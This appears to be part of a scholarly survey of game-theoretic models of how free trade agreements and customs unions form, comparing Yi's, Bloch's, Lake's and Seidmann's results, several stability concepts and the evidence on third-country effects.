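Governments rarely pay each other money to sign trade agreements. Seidmann and Aghion et al. both defend the assumption of side payments by pointing to other kinds of compensation. Trade agreements usually cover more than trade, and a government can give way on product or labour standards in return for access to a market. Aghion et al. mention the political reforms that Mexico was expected to make to join the North American Free Trade Agreement. Seidmann adds that trade agreements rarely remove all tariffs at once, so a country can compensate its partner by letting the partner cut tariffs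 more slowly.

Unlike these concessions, a payment in the models takes from one country exactly what it gives another, so it leaves the world total unchanged. A slower tariff cut postpones some of the gains that the countries are trying to divide. A labour standard may hurt one government far more than it helps the other. If compensation reduces the total too much, there may not be enough left to satisfy everyone.

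How much this matters depends on the size of the payment. To persuade two insiders in the profit example to accept free trade, the outsider would have to pay each just over 0.06, or about 2 percent of a free-trade profit. Under Seidmann's rules, patient members of a customs union would demand much more, and the outsider would pay 0.43 in every period, or about 14 percent of its free-trade profit. Non-trade concessions could plausibly cover the smaller payment, but it is harder to see how they could cover the larger one year after year. The members' reason for signing first depends on collecting that larger payment.

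## More than three identical countries

With three countries, the one left out of a bloc has nobody else to sign with. With more countries, those left out can form their own bloc, and a country that stays out may have many others to free ride on. Sang-Seung Yi studied these possibilities in two papers that share a trade model. Countries can form customs unions of any size in *Endogenous formation of customs unions under imperfect competition* (1996), and they can form FTAs in *Free-Trade Areas and Welfare* (1998, published in a journal in 2000).

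There are *N* identical countries with one firm each. Every firm sells in every country, and each government sets tariffs to maximise national welfare, or the union's joint welfare if it belongs to one. The firms' goods can be anything from unrelated to identical. The figures below assume identical goods unless stated, with demand of 1 − *p* at price *p* and no production costs. With three countries, this is the oligopoly in which an outsider's tariff is 3/10 and FTA members' tariff on the outsider is 1/7.

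A country can belong to only one bloc, even if the bloc is an FTA, so no country can become a hub. This rules out the race between insiders that drives many of the three-country results.

### Why outsiders lose from customs unions and gain from FTAs

Suppose there are five countries and one bloc forms. The table shows the tariff that members charge on an outsider's goods and how much the outsider then sells in each member's market.

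| Countries in the bloc | FTA: tariff | FTA: outsider's sales | Customs union: tariff | Customs union: outsider's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.123 | 0.176 | 0.020 |

An outsider faces tougher competition in a member's market once the other members' goods enter duty-free, but tariff complementarity also leads members to cut their tariffs on the outsider's goods. The cut is large enough to outweigh the extra competition under an FTA but not under a customs union.

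The union keeps a higher tariff because, as in the endowment example, its members take one another's exporters into account. (The formula for a union's tariff printed in the 1998 paper gives figures that are too low. Those in the table come from maximising the members' joint welfare.)

An FTA therefore benefits every country in Yi's model. Members sign only if they gain, and outsiders gain from the lower tariffs. But if outsiders do well, countries may prefer to stay out.

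### Open membership and unanimous consent

Yi compared two rules for joining a bloc. Under open membership, all countries announce an "address" at the same time and those with the same address form a bloc, so any country can join any bloc. Under unanimous consent, countries propose blocs in turn, and a bloc forms only if everyone invited accepts. The two games differ in the timing of moves as well as the admission rule, and Yi used Nash equilibrium for the first and stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium for the second.

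| | Open membership | Unanimous consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Customs unions** | global free trade is the only equilibrium | typically two unions of unequal size |
| **FTAs, identical goods** | global free trade is an equilibrium with up to 9 countries | global free trade is the only equilibrium with up to 8 countries; with 9, FTAs of 7 and 2; with 10, FTAs of 7 and 3 |

The problem with customs unions is exclusion, as in the three-country examples where two members shut out the third. With identical goods, exclusion arises in Yi's model once there are five countries. Four can form a union and earn 487.3 each (welfare is in thousandths from here on), compared with 486.1 under free trade. The fifth country gets 418.2, less than the 444.4 it would get with no agreements. Under open membership, the fifth country joins the union.

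The four countries could try to exclude the fifth by announcing a new address together. Coalition-proofness, unlike Nash equilibrium, would allow this move, since none of the four would want to break the pact. But the fifth country could follow them to the new address.

How often the rule matters depends on how substitutable the goods are. Loke and Winters (2010), in *Why Open Regionalism Is Not Always Good*, simulated Yi's model with five countries and goods that are only moderate substitutes. In this case, a union of four would admit the fifth country voluntarily, because members' welfare would rise from 10.776 to 10.781.

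Loke and Winters also showed that open membership does not guarantee free trade when countries differ, because the largest country may refuse to join. In Yi's model, a richer country spends its extra income on a good that everyone trades freely, so it has no more market power than a poor one. In Loke and Winters's model, higher income raises demand for the taxed goods, and costs rise with output. In one of their simulations, a country with 60 percent of the world's endowment does slightly better with no agreements (51.608) than in a union of all five countries (51.602).

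### Free riding on a large FTA

For FTAs, the problem is that countries want to leave. Suppose ten countries are in global free trade and one of them quits. It can charge the others a tariff of 0.176, while they charge it only 0.014 because they have so many other duty-free suppliers. The country that leaves gets 496.4 instead of 495.9. With nine countries, it would lose slightly by leaving, getting 494.95 instead of 495.00.

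May reported Yi's limit as nine countries. That is correct for open membership, but under unanimous consent free trade already fails at nine. The calculation also applies to networks of bilateral agreements. Goyal and Joshi found that the complete network is pairwise stable when governments choose their tariffs. With ten countries, a country that cancels a single agreement does lose, ending with 493.9, but a country that cancels all nine agreements gains, so the network fails May's stricter test.

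Open membership can also leave countries short of free trade when there are only a few of them. With four countries, two FTAs of two members each are an equilibrium in Yi's address game. Each country gets 468.8, and would get 466.6 if it left its partner to join the other pair. Each would get 480.0 if the two FTAs merged, but no country can bring about the merger alone. Free trade is also an equilibrium, and the Nash concept does not determine which of the two will occur. Under unanimous consent, the first proposer would invite the other three countries, and they would accept.

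### Bloch's game

The consent rule comes from Bloch's *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (1996). "Externalities" means that a group's payoff depends on which other groups form, and "fixed payoff division" means that members cannot bargain over shares.

1. The first player proposes a group that includes itself.
2. The players it has invited answer in a fixed order. If one refuses, that player makes the next proposal.
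3. If all accept, the group forms and its members leave the game. They can neither admit anyone later nor break up.
4. The first of the remaining players then makes a proposal, and so on until every player is in a group, possibly alone.

Players do not discount the future, but those who never reach an agreement get nothing. Bloch looked for equilibria in which a player's choice depends only on the groups already formed and the current offer. Such an equilibrium may not exist when players are unequal. For example, if *a* most wants to join with *b*, *b* with *c* and *c* with *a*, someone has a reason to hold out under every arrangement.

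Identical players all want the same size of group, so the game can be simplified. The first player chooses a group size, the next player in line chooses a size for a group drawn from the remaining players, and so on. This simplified game gives the right answer as long as groups that form earlier earn more per member than groups that form later. Otherwise a player might refuse an early offer in the hope of joining a later group.

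Bloch applied the game to cartels. With ten identical firms that choose quantities, the first stays out and the other nine form a cartel. The outsider earns nine times as much as each cartel member, but each member still earns more than it would if all ten firms competed. The first firm can stay out because it knows that the others will form the cartel without it.

### A worked case with nine countries

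The same reasoning explains why nine countries in Yi's model end up in FTAs of seven and two. In his model, a country's best tariff depends only on the size of its own FTA. FTAs that have already formed therefore add the same amount to the welfare of every remaining country, and do not affect what those countries choose. We can work backward from the number of countries left:

- **Two, three or four left:** they all form one FTA.
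- **Five left:** the proposer takes one partner, and the other three form an FTA.
- **Six left:** the proposer takes one partner, and the other four form an FTA.
- **Seven or eight left:** they all form one FTA.

Suppose that two countries have already formed an FTA and seven remain. If the seven stay together, each gets 492.2. A proposer who took one partner would get 493.3 if the other five stayed together, but they would split into groups of two and three, which would leave the proposer with 489.9. The seven stay together because each knows that one departure would set off another.

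The first proposer can now compare its nine options.

| Size of first FTA | What the others do | Welfare of each member of the first FTA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (stays alone) | one FTA of 8 | 494.95 |
| **2** | **one FTA of 7** | **496.63** |
| 3 | FTAs of 2 and 4 | 491.62 |
| 4 | FTAs of 2 and 3 | 490.51 |
| 5 | one FTA of 4 | 493.18 |
| 6 | one FTA of 3 | 492.65 |
| 7 | one FTA of 2 | 492.19 |
| 8 | one country alone | 491.55 |
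| 9 (global free trade) | nobody left | 495.00 |

It chooses one partner, and the two trade freely with each other while free riding on the low tariffs of the other seven. The open-membership test does not detect this move because a country gains by leaving free trade only if one other country leaves with it.

The nine countries still get about 93 percent of the gain from moving from no agreements to global free trade, and each has more than the 468.8 it would have with no agreements. If countries could pay one another, the seven could compensate the pair for agreeing to a merger. Each of the seven would gain 2.8 from the merger and each of the pair would lose 1.6, so a payment of about 0.5 from each of the seven would be enough.

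If the same nine countries can form only customs unions, the first proposer picks a large bloc instead of a small one, and eight countries form a union without the ninth. Each member gets 497.8, while the ninth gets 437.8, far less than it would get with no agreements. The first mover benefits from joining the large bloc, whereas with FTAs it benefits from staying out.

### Countries that make mistakes

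Bloch's players commit permanently. *The evolution of free trade networks* (Zhang, Cui and Zu, 2014) studied short-sighted countries that keep revising their bilateral agreements and occasionally make a random mistake. It used Goyal and Joshi's model, where several networks can be pairwise stable at once. Mistakes help to choose between them because, over a long period, the world spends most of its time in networks that are easy to reach by accident and hard to leave. The paper found that three countries end up in either partial or global free trade, while more than three end up only in global free trade.

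Under the payoffs with chosen tariffs, the number of countries can matter. With three countries, a single agreement is stable because the outsider slightly prefers not to sign. If it signs by mistake, the two spokes may sign with each other, which completes free trade. One mistake can also undo free trade, because two countries that accidentally cancel their agreement become spokes with payoffs of 440.1 each, and either may then drop the hub to get 440.8 as an outsider.

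Suppose three of four countries have agreements with one another and the fourth has none. The fourth country's welfare is 463.9, and it refuses to sign because one agreement would lower that to 451.5. If it signs by mistake, however, a second agreement raises its welfare to 463.1 and a third to 480.0, so one mistake can lead to free trade. Under free trade, two countries that accidentally cancel their agreement each fall to 463.1 and would fall further by cancelling another, so they sign again and restore free trade.

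This holds in the long run, but if mistakes are rare, a partial network can last a very long time before one dislodges it.

Daisaka and Furusawa (2014), in *Dynamic Free Trade Networks*, simulated the sequence of agreements among many countries and found that the outcome depends on how each period's proposer is chosen. If the proposer is always the country with the most to gain from a new FTA, the process leads to a single final network, which may or may not be global free trade. The simulations often end with the world divided into a few groups of unequal size, even though each agreement is bilateral and any two willing countries are free to sign one.

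## Why the same payoffs give different answers

The table applies each solution concept to the endowment and profit examples and shows whether three identical countries end up in global free trade. The two sequential columns use Lake's rules (without side payments) and Seidmann's (with them).

| | Pairwise stability | Coalition-proof, FTAs | Coalition-proof, customs unions | Largest consistent set | Sequential, no side payments | Sequential, side payments |
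|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Endowment example** | possibly (a single agreement is stable too) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Profit example** | yes | yes | no (a union of two) | possibly (the set contains all eight networks) | only if δ is below 6/7 | yes |

Free trade gives the largest world total in both examples, and almost every method predicts it in the endowment example. Pairwise stability also allows another outcome there because it lets at most two countries act at once. The methods disagree mostly in the profit example, where their answers on whether free trade will form range from yes to no, even though they use the same six payoffs.

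### Lake against Saggi and Yildiz

Lake's results for three identical countries are the opposite of Saggi and Yildiz's, but the two papers use different payoffs as well as different solution concepts. To separate the two influences, we need all four combinations of payoffs and solution concept, here with a discount factor of 0.9.

| | Coalition-proof test, FTAs | Lake's game, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
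| **Endowment example** | free trade | free trade |
| **Profit example** | free trade | one agreement for ever |

Free trade fails in only one of the four cells, so neither the payoffs nor the solution concept alone explains the failure. It fails only when insiders want to keep the outsider out and also take account of the spokes' later agreement. Using the coalition-proof test, Nken and Yildiz found that an exclusion incentive alone is not enough.

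The two studies also define a world without FTAs differently, but this does not explain the disagreement, because identical countries reach free trade under either definition. In Lake's version, countries can choose only between no agreement and free trade, while Saggi and Yildiz also allow two countries to make an MFN deal. *Bilateral trade agreements and the feasibility of multilateral free trade* (Saggi and Yildiz 2006), an earlier version of their paper, used the same two choices as Lake.

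### Changing one assumption at a time

In the failing cell, three identical countries with the payoffs of the profit example and a discount factor of 0.9 follow Lake's rules and stop at one FTA. Each row below starts from this case and changes only one thing.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the payoffs of the endowment example | free trade |
| Lower δ to 0.5 | free trade |
| Let countries pay one another | free trade |
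| Ban agreements between two countries | free trade |
| Each insider expects the other to sign with the outsider | free trade |
| Let countries cancel agreements | depends on who moves first |
| Let countries form customs unions | still a bloc of two |

Five of the seven changes restore free trade, so free trade fails only when an incentive to exclude is combined with patience, no payments and some trust between the insiders.

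The two examples differ in many ways besides the exclusion incentive, including what governments care about and how firms compete. To isolate the incentive, we can keep the endowment model and lower only the tariff ceiling, from 0.25 to 0.10. The payoffs, in thousandths, are then 354 for a hub, 338 for an insider, 333 for a country in free trade, 330 for a country without agreements, 320 for a spoke and 314 for an outsider. This is the same order as in the profit example.

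Pairwise stability, coalition-proofness and the largest consistent set (LCS) depend only on how countries rank the networks. At the lower ceiling, each therefore gives the same answer as in the profit example, even though governments here maximise national welfare and markets are competitive. The outcome of Lake's game also depends on the size of the payoff differences, and its threshold here is 0.76 instead of 0.86.

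The lower ceiling leads insiders to prefer exclusion and the outsider to prefer being a spoke. The outsider's new preference makes free trade the only pairwise stable network.

**Patience.** Pairwise stability and coalition-proofness count a country's payoff immediately after a move, while farsighted concepts count only its final payoff. Lake's game weighs the two using the discount factor δ, so its outcome can match either kind of test. In the profit example, an impatient insider becomes the hub, as the coalition-proof test predicts. A very patient insider keeps the exclusive agreement, as in Nakanishi's farsighted stable set, which contains only the single agreements.

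In the endowment example, patience has the opposite effect if countries can sign only one bilateral agreement at a time, because an impatient outsider stays out. Looking ahead can therefore help or hurt free trade. It helps if the next step makes a country worse off but the final outcome is good, and it hurts if the next step makes the country better off but the final outcome is worse than the present.

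All the stability tests let countries cancel agreements freely, while Lake and Seidmann make agreements permanent. If we apply Chwe's elimination procedure to the profit example again, but let countries add agreements and never cancel them, only four of the eight networks remain: free trade and the three single agreements.

- The empty network drops out because all three countries gain by moving to free trade and nobody can undo the move.
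- The hub-and-spoke networks drop out because the spokes gain by signing with each other and the hub cannot respond.
- A single agreement stays because an insider that signs with the outsider can expect the spokes to sign next, which would leave it with 3.00 instead of 3.06.

Much of the vagueness of the LCS in this example thus comes from free cancellation. The endowment example gives free trade under either assumption.

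Cancellation has a different effect in Lake's game. Insider A could sign with C, earn 3.42 as the hub for one period, and then cancel that agreement before B and C signed with each other. A would return to 3.06 having lost nothing, so B could hardly trust it to keep C out. If B and C signed before A cancelled, A could not return to 3.06 this way, because cancelling one agreement under free trade would make it a spoke with 2.70.

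**Side payments.** Side payments lead to free trade at every discount factor, provided that free trade gives the largest total. They need some means of enforcement, but the threat of being dropped from the union may be enough. Under Seidmann's rules, when patient members of a union admit a country late, it pays them a total of 0.43 per period and keeps 2.57. If it stopped paying, it would get 3.00 per period until the members dropped it, and 2.42 from then on. The members would want to drop it, because they earn more by themselves than with a newcomer that doesn't pay. A patient newcomer would therefore keep paying even if no court could force it to.

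Seidmann says that without payments a customs union would form only if a member's gain were more than one and a half times its gain from free trade. This condition is too strict. If nobody can pay, two countries prefer a permanent union if a member earns more than it would under free trade, and in the profit example a member's gain is 1.21 times its gain from free trade. Lake, who allows no payments, cites Bagwell and Staiger's view that real negotiations lie somewhere between bargaining over tariffs alone and bargaining with transfers.

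**The freedom to sign alone.** In the profit example, a customs union of two countries and an FTA between them have the same payoffs, so comparing them shows the effect of a member's freedom to sign with the outsider without its partner. If members lose that freedom, the outcome under the coalition-proof test is a bloc of two instead of free trade, and in Lake's game patience is no longer needed. If countries can pay one another, that freedom affects only how they share the gains.

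### Testing outcomes or modelling negotiations

Economists disagree about which kind of method is better, and the two examples help to show what each side is right about.

Seidmann contrasted his work with the literature that followed Jackson and Wolinsky, which he said studies "the stability of terminal states". Every negotiation in his model ends in free trade, so a test of the final network cannot show whether the countries went there directly or whether two of them formed a customs union first and made the third pay to join.

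A stability test also does not model how countries reach an outcome, so when free trade and a single agreement are both pairwise stable, as in the endowment example, it cannot predict which one will form.

Sequential games fill this gap with rules the modeller must choose. In the endowment example, an impatient outsider can block free trade only if nobody may propose a three-country deal, and the payoffs do not show whether that rule is right.

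The order of proposals also matters when countries differ. In Lake's model with a large, a medium and a small country, the two smaller ones may sign a permanent FTA while the large one free rides, but only if the small country proposes last. Lake regards this as a minor point because his main result holds for any order. He also sketches a case with four countries paired into two FTAs, where the same formula for the patience threshold applies.

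A game with fixed rules may still have many solutions. Seidmann and Lake both narrow them down by considering only Markov perfect equilibria, but Lake's game still has a second one, in which the insiders race to become the hub. Reporting a single prediction from such a game therefore requires an assumption about what governments expect of one another.

Chochua and colleagues defend using a stability concept for their model, which has 31 possible networks. They argue that writing down strategies and bargaining rules for all of them would complicate the analysis without adding insight. They class coalition-proofness and Markov perfection as "strategy-based" concepts, which they consider well suited to a single type of agreement negotiated under a specified protocol. Finding the LCS requires only the countries' rankings of the networks, so a computer can do it.

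Another objection to coalition-proofness is that it lets only members of the original group reconsider, which leaves out a possible sectoral deal between an FTA partner and the third country.

Grouping the two "strategy-based" concepts hides an important difference, however. Saggi and Yildiz's announcement game uses coalition-proofness, which limits who may respond, but the game has no order of moves, so the objection about arbitrary protocols applies much less to it. Lake's game uses Markov perfection, which needs an order of moves but lets every country respond when its turn comes, so the objection about missing responses does not apply. In the profit example, the two concepts give opposite answers whenever δ is above 6/7.

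Chochua and colleagues also describe trade agreements as durable, yet the LCS lets countries cancel them at no cost and without delay. Their finding that identical countries may stay in a hub-and-spoke network depends on this freedom to cancel. If agreements were permanent, the hub could not respond by cancelling, and nothing would deter the spokes from signing with each other.

### Same trade model, different concept

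Berens and colleagues offer the clearest comparison of two stability concepts on the same payoffs. They use the endowment model, allow only MFN deals, and compare their LCS results with the coalition-proof results of Saggi, Woodland and Yildiz (2013). The smaller countries own one unit of each export good, and the first column shows how much the larger ones own.

| Larger country or countries own | Coalition-proof test | Largest consistent set |
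|---|---|---|
| **One larger country:** up to 1.030 | free trade | free trade |
| 1.031 to 1.147 | not free trade | free trade and all three two-country deals |
| 1.148 to 1.374 | deal between the two smaller countries | free trade |
| 1.375 or more | deal between the two smaller countries | the same deal |
| **Two larger countries:** up to 1.015 | free trade | free trade |
| 1.015 to 1.203 | not free trade | free trade remains in the set |
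| above 1.203 | deal between the two larger countries | the same deal |

The concepts agree when countries are nearly identical or very unequal. Between these extremes, the coalition-proof test allows a small country to leave free trade and free-ride on a deal between the other two, but under the LCS the risk that this deal could collapse deters the country from leaving.

Berens and colleagues find the LCS prediction more convincing. Their case is strong in the range from 1.148 to 1.374, where the small country left in the deal would rather have no agreement. It is weaker between 1.031 and 1.147, where the small country would have to give up a deal it prefers to no agreement, purely in the hope that free trade would follow. If renegotiation took several years, it might prefer to keep the deal. The LCS leaves out this delay because its moves take no time.

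The choice of stability concept can reverse a conclusion about policy. With the coalition-proof test, Saggi and Yildiz found cases in which free trade is stable only if FTAs are legal, and none in which FTAs prevent it. Berens and colleagues used the LCS to compare a world with both FTAs and MFN deals to one with MFN deals alone. They found that allowing FTAs reduced the range of country sizes at which free trade was stable and never extended it. Under the coalition-proof test, FTAs help by threatening a free rider with discrimination. Under the LCS, the fear that an MFN deal will collapse already deters much of the free riding, so FTAs mainly create new ways to exclude a country.

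The profit example does not support Berens and colleagues' speculation that farsighted governments will in general be more inclined towards free trade. In that example, short-sighted governments end up in free trade, while the LCS excludes nothing and the farsighted stable set excludes free trade.

### How long negotiations take

In Lake's game, every agreement takes one period to negotiate. His examples show how much the time varies, even with the same partner. Canada opened formal talks with South Korea in 2005 and had an agreement in 2014. The United States started a year later and reached its agreement in 2007, though Congress did not pass it until 2011. Australia began in 2009 and finished in 2014. A country that starts late can therefore overtake one that starts early, which cannot happen if a fixed order of proposals decides who becomes the hub.

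An insider's decision depends on how long it can expect to remain the hub, which we can work out from the dates Lake gives. The last column applies the 6/7 threshold from the profit example to show the most an insider can discount the future each year and still prefer the exclusive agreement.

| Hub | Spokes | Years as hub | Insider keeps others out if it discounts by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
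| United States | Canada and Panama | 1 (2012 to 2013) | 16.7% |
| United States | Canada and Peru | 2 (2007 to 2009) | 8.0% |
| United States | Chile and Australia | 4 (2005 to 2009) | 3.9% |
| Japan | Chile and Malaysia | 5 (2007 to 2012) | 3.1% |
| United States | Canada and Israel | 8 (1989 to 1997) | 1.9% |
| United States | Canada and Jordan | 11 (2001 to 2012) | 1.4% |

Most governments would count as patient enough to exclude the third country if a hub position lasted one or two years, but hardly any would if it lasted eight or eleven. The table probably understates the typical duration, because Lake chose cases in which the spokes eventually signed with each other. Every one of these insiders also went on to sign a second agreement, so none of them is an example of exclusion.

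Lake adds that politics affects how patient a government is. A party that expects to stay in power puts more weight on the future, and term limits may reduce that weight.

### Are agreements binding?

Seidmann treats each agreement as legally binding, so it can end only if all its signatories consent. Lake also assumes that agreements last. He cites a sunk-cost explanation and other trade economists who consider the assumption realistic, but he gives no figure for how often governments dissolve agreements.

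Seidmann's assumption is too strong as a statement about law. The European Union's treaty allows a member to leave two years after giving notice, even without a deal, and the United Kingdom left in 2020. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets any of the three withdraw on six months' notice.

Berens and colleagues cite Brexit as a reason to use a concept that allows cancellation. They also point to Britain's 1961 application to join the European Economic Community while it belonged to the rival European Free Trade Association (EFTA). They argue that coalition-proofness has trouble with this episode because Britain was negotiating with countries outside its own group. But Britain did not enter the Community until 1973, and although the LCS allows for the move, it gives no weight to the twelve-year delay.

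Recent events in North America fit neither assumption well. In March 2025 the United States put 25 percent tariffs on goods from Canada and Mexico, and within days exempted those that met the rules of origin in the three countries' trade agreement. On 1 July 2026 it declined to extend the agreement (Lawder 2026, *US declines to extend North American trade deal*). The agreement stays in force for another ten years, with a review every year, and then expires unless all three countries renew it. By November the United States was charging 50 percent on about $20 billion of Canadian goods (Mendoza 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*). That is just over 1 percent of the nearly $1.6 trillion in goods the three countries trade each year.

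In the models, two countries either have an agreement and charge each other no tariffs, or have none and charge the full tariff. The United States has kept its agreement while taxing part of the trade it covers. It has also declined to extend the agreement, starting a ten-year countdown to expiry that it can stop by renewing, which gives it something to bargain with. It then went ahead with a bilateral round of talks with Mexico. None of the three-country games includes an agreement with an expiry date or a partner that partly breaks its commitments.

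We can still estimate how doubts about the future would change Lake's result. If the whole pattern of agreements has a chance *q* of collapsing in every period, and what happens afterwards does not depend on which agreements existed before, a country discounts the future by δ(1 − *q*) instead of δ. With δ = 0.9 and a 5 percent chance of collapse, the effective discount factor is 0.855, just below the threshold of 6/7. The insiders would no longer keep the third country out, because the exclusive agreement might not last long enough to be worth protecting.

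In the profit example, unreliable agreements therefore make expansion more likely, although the resulting free trade is no more reliable. The calculation does not include deliberate cancellation by one member, which would depend on who could respond and how quickly.

### Evidence on third countries

Data on which countries sign with whom might help to choose between the models. Chen and Joshi (2010), in *Third-Country Effects on the Formation of Free Trade Agreements*, found that a pair's existing agreements with third countries affect its decision to sign, in addition to the two countries' own economic characteristics. Lake reports that, besides the fourfold gap between pairs of spokes and insider-outsider pairs, they found that countries are more likely to sign when their joint market is larger, and that the larger of two insiders is more likely to become the hub.

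*Third-Country Effects in the Formation of Free Trade Agreements*, a 2008 version of the study, compares countries that have one exclusive FTA with countries in a world without FTAs. It finds that having the exclusive agreement makes a country more eager to sign another. The immediate gains from signing in both examples fit this finding.

| Pair that might sign | Endowment example (thousandths) | Profit example (profit × 16) |
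|---|---|---|
| Two countries without agreements | 12.14 each | 0.34 each |
| Insider and outsider | insider 29.81, outsider −4.36 | insider 0.36, outsider 0.28 |
| Two spokes | 13.31 each | 0.30 each |

In both columns, an insider gains more from its second agreement than from its first. With the endowment payoffs, the outsider's loss can explain the fourfold gap even if governments are short-sighted. With the profit payoffs, an insider and an outsider gain about as much as two spokes, so explaining the gap would require insiders who look ahead and refuse.

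Spokes may also sign more often for reasons that neither example includes, such as having already accepted similar rules from the same hub. Researchers might be able to tell which explanation is right from records of failed or abandoned talks, since the endowment example implies that outsiders refuse and the profit example implies that insiders do. Records of completed agreements cannot settle the question because they do not show which country refused.
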